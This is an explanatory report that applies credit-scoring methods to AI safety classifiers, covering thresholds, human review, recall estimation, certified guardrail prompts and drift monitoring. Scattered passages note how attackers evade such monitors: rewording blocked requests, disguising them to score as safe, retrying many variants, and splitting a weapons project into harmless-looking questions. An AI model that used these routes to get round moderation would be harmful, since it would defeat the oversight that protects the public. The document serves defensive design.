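To save computing costs, the Federal Reserve used ordinary least squares instead of logistic regression, coding good borrowers as 1,000 and bad ones as 0. Each point therefore represents a tenth of a percentage point in the predicted probability that a borrower is good. On one of its scorecards, having five or more serious blemishes lowers the score by 425 points, or 42.5 percentage points. Enough blemishes can push the predicted probability below zero, which can't happen with log-odds.

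Weight of evidence is infinite for a bin with no bad loans, so the lender has to merge the bin with a neighbour or add a small number to each count. With a harm as rare as weapons help, most bins might contain no harmful requests and so have the same problem.

### Why lenders separate default from loss

A credit score estimates only the *probability of default*. To find out how much money a loan is likely to lose, lenders also estimate the *exposure at default*, the amount the borrower will owe at that point, and the *loss given default*, the share of that amount the lender won't recover. They multiply the three:

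expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Two borrowers with the same score can have very different expected losses:

| | Mortgage | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | 2% | 2% |
| Loss given default | 20% | 80% |
| Exposure at default | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss | $800 | $160 |

The mortgage lender can sell the house, so it loses a smaller share, but it has far more money at stake.

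Lenders separately estimate the probability of default, the share of the debt they would lose in a default, and the exposure, which is the amount owed at the time of default. They do this because each depends on different causes and data. Losing a job makes default more likely, while falling house prices raise the loss from a mortgage default. Every loan provides evidence about the probability of default, but only defaulted loans show how much a lender recovers. Exposure can also change after approval. For example, a cardholder with a $10,000 limit may owe $3,000 today and $9,000 by the time of default.

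Multiplying the average default rate by the average loss per default can understate the expected loss if the two rise together. Suppose good and bad years are equally common. In a good year, 1% of borrowers default and the lender loses 20% of what they owe. In a bad year, 5% default and the lender loses 50%. The simple averages are 3% and 35%, which give an expected loss of 1.05% of the amount lent. The true figure is (0.2% + 2.5%)/2 = 1.35%. The lender can correct this by averaging the loss over defaults instead of years. Five of every six defaults happen in bad years, so this average is 45%.

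Expected harm has the same form, with severity in place of the last two terms, and its estimate can be wrong for the same reason. If the weapons requests that score highest also tend to be the most dangerous, using the category's average severity will understate their expected harm.

### Rules outside the score

Lenders use other rules alongside the total. Lending Club, a US online lender, had a hard floor on applicants' credit scores. Among its applications from 2014, the lowest score for a funded loan was 662, and 66% of declined applications were below that (Bücker, 2026, *The price of a weak shadow variable*). The floor works like a single-signal trigger, because no income or employment record can make up for a score of 600.

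An *override* is a staff decision to go against the scorecard. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an applicant who passes the scorecard but is declined by staff because of a county court judgment (a UK court order to pay a debt). Overrides let a lender use facts that the scorecard leaves out. The Federal Reserve points out that they also create a legal risk, because staff might make exceptions for some groups and not for others. A lender that doesn't record its reasons for overrides will also find it hard to learn from its data later, because the variables on file no longer explain who got a loan.

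Lenders often use separate scorecards for different kinds of applicants. The Federal Reserve used three and measured the performance of each with the KS statistic. This is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of bad borrowers and the share of good borrowers who score that low or lower.

| Credit record | Share of sample | Went bad within 18 months | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious blemishes | 58.9% | 7.4% | 53.4% |
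| Two or fewer accounts | 9.9% | 34.8% | 72.3% |
| Serious blemishes | 31.2% | 64.7% | 61.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | 28.0% | 73.0% |

The model's performance figure is higher for the whole population than for any one group, because the overall figure also reflects how well the model tells the groups apart. Most people are in the group where the model performs worst. A safety score could similarly look good overall just by separating anonymous users from verified businesses, while ranking requests poorly within both groups.

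### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in US lending, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must apply it, including how they tell applicants about a refusal. A refused applicant has a right to the specific reasons, and "your score was too low" isn't enough.

A scorecard makes it fairly easy to explain a decision. The applicant with 547 points got 36 fewer than the maximum for missed payments and 16 fewer for account age, so the missed payment is the main reason. A borrower who learns this can start paying on time, which lowers the risk. A deployer that stored the separate signals could explain a blocked request in the same way, but an attacker who learns that the jailbreak classifier fired will reword the request and be just as dangerous.

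The 2026 changes to Regulation B did not alter the duty to give reasons. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule took effect on July 21 and makes three changes. It removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be illegal because of its unequal effect on a protected group, even if the lender treated everyone alike. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the consumer-law organisation NCLC, argues that the rule severely weakens fair-lending enforcement.

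US bank regulators also replaced their guidance on statistical models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, to have independent experts challenge it, and to watch for several models that depend on the same data or assumptions. The last point also applies to safety classifiers trained on the same labels. The guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. It excludes fixed rules with no statistical basis, so it would probably cover a fitted scorecard but not a rule that automatically declines applications.

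Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope too, because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. A bank that used a language model to judge requests would therefore have to work out its own controls. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, one of the three regulators, withdraws its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

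### How well credit scores predict default

Credit scores rank borrowers very well. In the Federal Reserve's study, 78.4% of people in the bottom 30% of scores had at least one account go bad over the next 18 months, compared with 1.8% of people in the top 30%. The study took these figures from TransRisk, a commercial score that existed before the 18 months began, so its developers couldn't have fitted it to the outcomes.

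Credit scores ranked borrowers by risk within every demographic group the Federal Reserve examined, but the same score didn't mean the same risk in each group. Among Black borrowers with new accounts, 21.7% had one go bad, compared with the 18.3% predicted from their scores. For recent immigrants, on a stricter measure of new accounts, the rate was more than a quarter lower than predicted. The report suggests that immigrants' short credit histories make them look like young people, who tend to have more trouble repaying. A safety classifier could likewise rank requests well in two languages and still need a different calibration curve for each.

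Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used score with a machine learning model and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model did better for young, low-income and minority borrowers, whose credit records tend to contain less useful information.

### The 2008 mortgage crisis

The Federal Reserve's data end in December 2004, before US house prices fell. In the years before the crisis, many mortgage lenders treated a score of 620 as an important cutoff. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) compared subprime loans made to borrowers just above and just below that score. The borrowers above 620 should have been slightly safer, but their loans defaulted about 10% to 25% more often.

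They argue that lenders took less care in checking borrowers above the cutoff because those loans were easier to sell to investors. Bubb and Kaufman (2014) dispute the role of investors and trace the cutoff to guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big government-sponsored mortgage companies. But in both accounts, lenders checked borrowers less carefully because they had passed the cutoff. The same could happen with a safety score if reviewers, or the developers of the main model, come to assume that anything under the threshold is fine.

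*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) found that a model fitted to loans made when lenders sold few loans to investors predicted too few defaults once such sales became common. Investors saw only certain facts about each borrower, such as the credit score, and lenders gradually stopped paying attention to everything else. Borrowers with a given score therefore became riskier over time.

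### How borrowers game the score

Borrowers can also raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. A cardholder can add someone to an account as an *authorised user*, who may use the card but doesn't have to repay the debt. Parents do this to help their children build a credit history. In 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against BoostMyScore, which charged people to become authorised users on strangers' cards. The commission said the company made false promises about how much their scores would improve.

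In the small scorecard above, a person whose only account is a year old loses 16 points. If a stranger's ten-year-old card appears on that person's record, the 16-point loss becomes a 16-point gain. This 32-point increase triples the predicted odds of repayment, although nothing about the borrower has changed. The weight of evidence for old accounts came from people who had really kept an account for years.

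The scorecard's other variable, missed payments, is harder to fake, because the only honest way to avoid missed payments is to pay on time. Safety signals also differ in how easy they are to fake. An attacker can easily change the tone of a request or claim to be a researcher, but can't easily get instructions for a weapon without eventually asking for them. A deployer should be wary of lowering the risk score much on the basis of signals that are easy to change.

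### Missing outcomes

A lender never finds out whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, because earlier decisions determine which cases get a label. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls training only on accepted cases naive, because those cases are not a representative sample of all applicants.

*Hidden Tails* (2026) uses Lending Club's records for 2012, when the company received 390,644 applications and rejected 337,277 of them. Of the 53,367 loans it issued, 8,644 (16%) defaulted. The default rate among all applicants would be 2% if every rejected applicant would have repaid and 89% if none would have. The data alone can't rule out either extreme.

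*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that exist only if the case is accepted. Both kinds apply to a blocked request. A reviewer can still check whether the request asked for help with a weapon, but no one can label whether the user would have hurt anyone with the answer, because the user never got one.

### Reject inference and its limits

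*Reject inference* is the practice of estimating how declined applicants would have behaved and adding those estimates to the training data. It is hard to test because the true outcomes are missing. Kozodoi and colleagues had unusually good data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have declined. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those it accepted in the usual way.

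The team tried different ways of handling the declined applicants when training scorecards, then tested the scorecards on the random loans. The last column shows the share of bad loans if the lender accepts only the applicants the scorecard rates safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of declined applicants | AUROC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
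| Label them all bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by a score cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Label a share of each score band bad | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every declined applicant as bad did by far the most damage. A safety team makes the same mistake if it trains its next classifier with every blocked request labelled harmful, because the new classifier then learns the old one's false alarms.

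The best method was bias-aware self-learning, which Kozodoi and colleagues developed themselves. It labels only the declined applicants about whom its model is confident, retrains the model with them, and repeats this until the estimated performance stops improving. The gain was still modest, and the team concludes that reject inference has limited potential to improve scorecards.

They found a much larger benefit in correcting how lenders test their scorecards. Testing on accepted borrowers alone typically gave an AUROC wrong by about 0.12. Their alternative also includes declined applicants, assigns them outcomes at random according to their estimated risk, and averages the results over many draws. This method reduced the error to about 0.01. It needs reasonable initial risk estimates, although in simulations even poor ones were better than ignoring the declined applicants.

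Statistical corrections can also fail without obvious signs. One family of methods needs a variable that predicts default but had no direct influence on the lender's decision. Bücker re-examined a 2013 analysis he had co-authored, which applied this approach to 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The original analysis used the length of time applicants had lived at their current address. This variable had played almost no part in the bank's decisions, but it didn't predict default. The evidence for a link was 0.33 on a scale where the usual minimum is 10. After correction, the data contained about as much information as 154 applications.

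None of the bank's other 12 variables would have worked, and neither would any of six in Lending Club's much larger dataset. Bücker argues that this was bound to happen because a lender uses whatever predicts default, so any variable that predicts default will also have influenced its decisions. A safety service that blocks requests using every useful signal it has would have the same problem.

*AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit scorecard for small businesses in Malaysia. The scorecard rated 97% of 264 rejected applicants as high risk and none as low risk, which the paper takes as a sign that the rejections reflected genuine risk. But it was trained only on approved applicants, and nobody knows whether any of the 264 would have repaid, so this kind of check can easily be circular. Using a guard model to judge whether its own earlier blocks were right has the same weakness.

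Monedo approved some loan applications at random, which avoids all these assumptions, but two-thirds of the loans went bad. A deployer might accept a similar share of bad results for mild insults, but it can't release instructions for weapons at random. For severe categories, it has to rely instead on people reading a sample of what it blocked.

### Estimating risk when almost nobody defaults

Some borrowers, such as governments and large banks, default so rarely that a lender may have no defaults on record. The observed default rate is then zero, which is too low. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) suggests using the highest default rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data. *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023) describes this method as widely used.

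If none of n independent borrowers defaults, the upper limit on the default probability at confidence level γ is 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/n). At 95% confidence, this is the formula given earlier for a test without any missed requests. Pluto and Tasche add a way to share evidence between risk grades. They assume that the lender has ranked the grades correctly, so grade A can't be riskier than B, or B riskier than C. The most cautious assumption about A is then that it is as risky as B and C, which allows the lender to pool all three grades.

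In their example, grade A has 100 borrowers, B has 400 and C has 300. The limit for A uses all 800 borrowers, the limit for B uses the 700 in B and C, and the limit for C uses only its own 300.

| Grade | No defaults, 50% confidence | No defaults, 95% confidence | Three defaults, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09% | 0.37% | 0.97% |
| B | 0.10% | 0.43% | 1.10% |
| C | 0.23% | 0.99% | 1.57% |

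In the last column, two of the defaults are in B and one is in C. Without pooling, the 95% limit for A with no defaults would be 2.95%, because 100 borrowers provide very little information about a rare event.

The limits rise sharply if borrowers tend to default together, for example in a recession. With a modest correlation taken from international banking rules, the 95% limit for grade C rises from 0.99% to 2.78%, even though nobody defaulted. Harmful requests can also cluster, for example when a new jailbreak spreads online, so a month with few or none is weaker evidence about the next month than the number of requests would suggest.

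A deployer could use this method for a weapons classifier by treating ranges of scores as grades and having people label a sample from each. But the choice of confidence level would strongly affect the composite. If weapons help has a severity of 1,000, an upper limit of 0.37% adds 3.7 points, as much as request A's entire expected harm. Upper limits are therefore better for deciding whether a whole category is under control than for ranking single requests. Pluto and Tasche think that confidence levels below 95% are more suitable for estimating default rates.

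The method also fails if the ranking is wrong. Attackers who learn to disguise their requests will end up in the range that looks safest, where pooling gives the lowest risk estimate.

### Where the comparison with lending fails

Lenders can observe default as a single outcome, but the measured rate depends on how they define it. The Federal Reserve tried five measures of bad performance, and the share of bad cases ranged from 3.4% of new accounts on the strictest measure to 28% of people on the broadest. The strictest measure excluded about 10% of new accounts, which contained more than half of the bad outcomes. Most of the excluded accounts were types, such as medical and utility bills, that often appear in the records only after something has gone wrong. Safety incidents have an extreme form of this recording problem, because a deployer usually learns of a harmful answer only if someone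 reports it.

Misuse also covers many different outcomes, such as harassing a colleague, committing fraud or trying to make a poison. These often happen months after the request and outside the service. No equivalent of a credit bureau records these events and matches them to the original request, so a deployer can't fit a scorecard to them as a lender can fit one to loan defaults.

Lenders can add up their losses because all of them are in money. A mortgage default that costs $40,000 is five times as bad for the lender as a card default that costs $8,000, and the comparison requires no moral judgement. A lender also can't lose much more than it lent, and most of the loss falls on the lender itself, which chose to take the risk. The harm from answering a weapons request has no such limit, and most of it would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

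## Setting thresholds and testing the score in use

A lender can set its cutoff by weighing the profit on a good loan against the loss on a bad one. A deployer can use the same calculation, but it has to choose its own figures for the harm of blocking a harmless request and the harm of allowing a harmful one.

### The cost-based threshold

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of a miss, and p a request's calibrated probability of being harmful. Blocking costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average and allowing costs p × C_FN, so, as with the earlier break-even threshold, blocking is cheaper when

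p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The earlier thresholds of 0.91 for toxicity, 0.50 for misuse and 0.01 for weapons help come from this formula, with a false alarm cost of 10 and miss costs of 1, 10 and 1,000. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that acting on the less likely possibility can be right. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

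The loss from a false alarm can also differ by category. If turning away a vaccine researcher counts as a loss of 50 instead of 10, the weapons threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.048. If blocking a harmless joke counts as a loss of only 1, the toxicity threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.50. A single threshold would be right for all categories only if the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the loss from a miss were the same in each.

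Many guard models use a default threshold of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, found that the F1 scores of ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard3 peaked at thresholds of around 0.1. A threshold of 0.1 isn't necessarily right either, because F1 doesn't measure how harmful each error is.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points, which can count the same loss twice. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, appear to make this mistake. They study when to send a language model's moderation decisions to a person, and set the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of an error. Their formula adds the cost of each error the system misses and subtracts it for each error a reviewer catches. Under that formula, a review is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 32%, whereas counting each error once raises the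 threshold to 64%.

The threshold also depends on calibration. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that fixed cost thresholds can't guarantee error rates when probabilities are poorly calibrated or overconfident. A deployer can instead try every threshold on labelled requests and keep the one with the lowest total cost, a method that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes. But if the harm is rare, the choice would depend on only a few harmful examples.

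Costs and base rates can even change which classifier is best. Hu compares models by

(1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the base rate and λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 9.8% of harmless items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B had rates of 18.6% and 8.7%. At a base rate of 5%, OLMo-2-7B has the lower cost if both errors count equally (0.12 against 0.18). If a miss is ten times as bad, Qwen2.5-32B does (0.22 against 0.36).

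### When to review instead of blocking

Besides allowing or blocking a request, the deployer can send it to human review. This example keeps the earlier review cost of 2 and assumes that reviewers are always right and that a false alarm has a cost of 10 in every category. Review then has a lower expected cost than allowing when p is above 2/C_FN, and a lower expected cost than blocking when p is below 1 − 2/10 = 0.80.

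| Category | Cost of a miss | Allow | Review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1 | Below 0.91 | Never | Above 0.91 |
| Misuse | 10 | Below 0.20 | 0.20–0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| Weapons help | 1,000 | Below 0.002 | 0.002–0.80 | Above 0.80 |

The cutoff for blocking is the same for misuse and weapons help because a perfect reviewer would stop the harm in either case, so blocking only saves the effort of a review. If reviewers let through 10% of real weapons requests, the expected loss from reviewing rises to 2 + 100p, and blocking has the lower expected loss when p is above 0.07. A deployer therefore has to measure its reviewers' error rate before deciding what to block automatically.

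### One harmful request in 100,000

Suppose one request in 100,000 asks for help with weapons, and a classifier has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Ten million requests would contain 100 harmful ones. The classifier catches 90 of them and also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so about one flag in 112 is correct.

A flagged request therefore has a 0.9% chance of being harmful. With the costs in the table, allowing it costs 8.9 on average, blocking it costs 9.9 and reviewing it costs 2, so the flag justifies a second check but not a block. If a miss cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, blocking would be better than allowing, but an accurate review would still cost less than either.

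Better recall would hardly help, because even a classifier that caught all 100 harmful requests would be right in only one flag out of 101. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would make one flag in 12 correct. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well language models check citations for errors, likewise finds that the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate is what matters. At a base rate of 2%, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 were false alarms. DeepSeek models that caught at least 89% of bad citations did even worse because they flagged so many good ones.

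The second check can be another classifier, as in Anthropic's two-stage system. A classifier with 90% recall, a 1% false positive rate and errors independent of the first check's would raise the share of correct flags to about 45%, but it would miss another nine harmful requests.

The same score can also have different thresholds for different actions. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) predicts which queries to a clinical language model will end in rejection. At a strict threshold, meant for withholding answers, 88% of the flags were correct, with three false alarms in the test set. Looser thresholds, meant for showing a warning, caught 94% to 99% of the rejections. They raised more false alarms, but a user who sees an unnecessary warning still gets the answer.

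### Working within a review budget

*Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) notes that Elkan's threshold depends only on costs, so it stays the same no matter how many requests exceed it. If more requests exceed it than reviewers can read, the deployer needs another way to choose which ones to review.

One method is to raise the assumed cost of a review, to reflect the other reviews it displaces, until the number of requests sent for review fits the budget. Suppose reviewers can read 200 requests a day, and the request counts below come from a service's logs:

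| Assumed cost of a review | Misuse reviewed | Weapons help reviewed | Requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20–0.80 | 0.002–0.80 | 750 |
| 4 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.004–0.60 | 290 |
| 5 | None | 0.005–0.50 | 190 |

As reviews become scarcer, the range of scores sent for review narrows from both ends, so the system allows more low-scoring requests and blocks more high-scoring ones automatically. If each review counts as a loss of 5, no misuse request is worth reviewing, because the better automatic decision has an expected loss of at most 5.

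Narrowing the range from above makes sense only if the system may block requests on its own. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) compares sending reviewers the comments with the highest toxicity scores to sending them those with the most uncertain scores. It suggests mixing the two if a moderator has to approve every removal, because reviewing only the uncertain comments would leave the most toxic ones up.

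According to *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024), the standard industry practice is to catch as much harmful content as possible while keeping the share of correct flags above a fixed level. That rule doesn't account for how many reviewers are available, so it can leave them idle one week and overwhelmed the next. The paper recommends minimising the total cost of the moderation system instead.

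### Recall for each category

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Taken literally, accuracy is a poor measure for rare harms. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a filter that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue that companies should report recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct).

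A deployer should report recall separately for each harm category, with the number of harmful examples and a confidence interval. With few examples, the interval is very wide:

| Harmful requests caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88.0% to 91.8% |

If a classifier catches nine of ten test requests, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its recall is 55.5% to 99.7%. The interval comes directly from the probabilities of each possible count. If the true recall were 55.5%, the classifier would catch nine or more of the ten only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 99.7%, it would catch nine or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The classifier could therefore catch nearly all such requests or only slightly more than half. If a new version catches seven, its interval is 34.8% to 93.3%, so the drop could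 easily be chance.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for differences between the test data and real traffic. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found that its input filter scored harmful prompts from the public set AdvBench much higher than unsafe prompts from another public set, XSTest. A threshold that stops most AdvBench prompts may therefore stop a much smaller share of other kinds of harmful prompts.

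The deployer should also measure recall at the threshold it will use. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that the detectors that ranked prompts best overall were not always the best at low false positive rates. When a harm is rare, reviewers can cope only with a low false positive rate.

### Certifying a limit on missed attacks

A deployer who tests 20 thresholds and picks the one with the fewest misses may have picked one that did well by chance. *Learn then Test* (2021) accounts for this using *distribution-free risk control*, which guarantees a limit on an error rate without assuming anything about how the data are distributed.

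Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, apply the method to language models that decide whether to block a message. Their judges return only "block" or "allow", so there is no score to put a threshold on. The team instead changes the judge's instructions, or system prompt:

1. Write N candidate prompts using only training data.
2. Run each one on a separate set of labelled attacks and count the misses.
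3. Calculate an upper confidence limit on each prompt's true miss rate. To allow a total chance of error of δ, give each prompt a chance of δ/N. This is the *Bonferroni correction*.
4. Keep the prompts whose upper limit is no higher than the target, α.
5. From those, choose the prompt that allows the most harmless messages. If none passed, don't certify any.

Dividing a δ of 10% among 20 prompts allows each prompt a 0.5% chance of error. One of the team's datasets, Deepset, had 149 attacks for certification. To be certified for a miss rate of at most 10%, a prompt could miss no more than five of them, or 3.4%. The larger BIPIA dataset had 903 attacks, so a prompt could miss about 67, or 7.4%. Certifying a 1% limit under the same rules would take 528 attacks without a single miss, and few deployers could collect that many for chemical weapons.

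The table shows results on new BIPIA messages, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GEPA is an ordinary prompt optimiser that doesn't enforce a limit.

| Method | Target | Attacks missed | Harmless messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 10% | 6% | 84% |
| Certified | 20% | 12% | 86% |
| Certified | 30% | 25% | 88% |
| GEPA | None | 33% | 90% |

This method found no prompt it could certify in four of 12 settings. A second version, CRISP, certified one in all 12. It uses the certification results to guide how it writes new prompts, but limits how much it learns from them so that the guarantee still holds. On 50 random splits of BIPIA with a target of 20%, CRISP certified a prompt in 49, and all 49 stayed below the target on test data. With a target of 30%, it certified a prompt in all 50, and all 50 stayed below the target. These results agree with the mathematics, but each test drew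 its certification and test messages from the same pool.

With at least 90% probability, the chosen prompt misses no more than a fraction α of new attacks drawn from the same distribution as the certification data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that this kind of guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is. A weak judge has to block more harmless messages to meet the target, or can't meet it at all.

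The guarantee no longer holds if the traffic changes. Suppose 90% of the certification attacks are direct and the judge misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are disguised and it misses half. The overall miss rate is 9.5%, below a 10% target. If attackers start disguising half of their attacks, the rate rises to 27.5%. Jawad and colleagues say that a change in the users or in the judge model can also invalidate the certificate. A certified average can also hide a badly covered category, such as the disguised attacks in this example. Jawad and colleagues leave policies with several categories for future work.

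The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who try repeatedly. When the team allowed up to 100 variations of each attack, at least one variation got past GEPA's prompt for 80% of the attacks. The CRISP prompt with a 10% target held this to 7% or less, but the test used only 30 attacks.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) controls false alarms instead, using a method tested on phishing and spam emails. The method scores 2,000 legitimate emails, then flags a new email only if its score would be among the highest in that group. With a target false positive rate of 1%, an ordinary threshold for Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails. The new method wrongly flagged 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. The ordinary threshold exceeded the target partly because the model used only 11 different scores, leaving few possible cutoffs. At 50,000 emails a day,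 of which 1% are phishing, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 1.5% would add about 250 reviews a day.

### Sampling what the system let through

Recall in use depends on how many harmful requests the system allowed, and the deployer can estimate that number only by having people label some of the allowed requests. Lawyers who search large document collections measure *elusion*, which *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) defines as the fraction of excluded documents that are relevant. The equivalent for a safety filter is the fraction of unflagged requests that are harmful.

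Suppose a service handles a million requests a month, and reviewers confirm that 40 of the flagged ones are harmful. They then label a random sample of 3,000 unflagged requests and find none harmful. At 95% confidence, up to 0.1% of unflagged requests could still be harmful, or about 1,000 missed requests. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 4% to 100%.

Wei and colleagues found in simulations that *stratified sampling*, in which people label a larger share of the posts that a classifier rates as suspicious, greatly reduces the labeling this takes. For the service above, suppose a classifier picks out 5,000 suspicious requests from the unflagged ones, and reviewers find four harmful requests in a random sample of 1,000 of those. That suggests about 20 misses among the 5,000 and, if the other unflagged requests contain none, a recall of 40/60, or 67%.

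The deployer should select the suspicious requests with a different classifier from the one it is testing, because a classifier's own scores can't be used to find requests that it confidently misjudges. A small random sample can still find attacks that both classifiers miss. Reviewers should also sample automatically blocked requests to count false alarms.

### Watching for drift

Even good sampling is slow, so deployers also watch for *drift*, a change in traffic that makes a classifier less reliable. Counting blocked requests isn't enough to detect it, because a new attack that gets past the classifier doesn't raise the count.

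*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) estimates how likely each of a classifier's verdicts is to be wrong. It uses two small probes that read the classifier's internal state. One checks "safe" verdicts for missed violations, and the other checks "unsafe" verdicts for harmless content that was blocked. In all 60 comparisons, the corrected verdicts were more accurate with separate probes than with a shared one.

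The probes are trained on labelled examples, but monitoring needs no labels. The monitor counts how often the estimated chance of a correct verdict is low and keeps a running total of the excess over the normal rate. When this total passes a limit, the monitor raises an alarm and people label a fresh sample.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated drift by gradually adding content from a harm category absent from the probes' training data. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the new category had reached a median of 11.5% of traffic. By that point, about 400 items from the new category would have arrived. This is fast enough to detect a large wave of attacks. But if weapons requests rose from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, they would still be a tiny share of traffic, and the monitor would probably not raise an alarm.

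The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without drift. A simpler test, which compared the distribution of the classifier's scores over time, also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms. So a deployer who can see only the scores can still monitor drift well.

In a separate experiment, probes retrained on the new labels met the required standard in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels. The retrained probes caught more violations than the old ones in only 44 of those 79 cases. Many of the other 35 retrainings may therefore have been unnecessary. All the drift was simulated, and these experiments used one classifier, LlamaGuard3.

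### Tracking and replacing components

A deployer should track each signal as well as the composite, because changes in two signals can cancel out. With weights of 0.5 for weapons help and 0.1 for toxicity, a fall of 0.004 in the average weapons score offsets a rise of 0.02 in the average toxicity score. The average composite stays the same even though the weapons classifier may have stopped working. Averages can also hide changes at the top of the range, so counting the requests that exceed a few fixed scores on each signal helps.

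These counts can't distinguish a change in the traffic from a change in a classifier. To tell them apart, the deployer can run a fixed set of requests through every classifier each day. If a classifier's scores for those requests change, the classifier has changed. This is especially useful for services like OpenAI's, where the provider upgrades the model.

Replacing one classifier affects the whole composite, because the new one may differ in its scale, its errors and its overlap with the other signals. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new model, scoring a fresh set of legitimate examples and recalculating the cutoffs before deploying it. For a composite, the deployer also has to refit the calibration curve and the combination rule, then measure recall again in each category. Before the new version affects any user, the deployer can run it and the old one on the same traffic to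 see which decisions would change.

Setting thresholds and testing the score require logs that record each component score, the total, the model versions, the thresholds, the action taken and any reviewer's verdict. The deployer can then recalculate old decisions with new weights. The logs should also distinguish a low score from a missing one, such as the 0 that OpenAI returns for categories it hasn't checked. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide says that each result lists which inputs, text or images, the model checked for each category, and that a failed check can return an error instead of scores. Even with complete logs, scoring requests one at a time can't detect risk spread over many, such as a weapons project split into harmless-looking questions.
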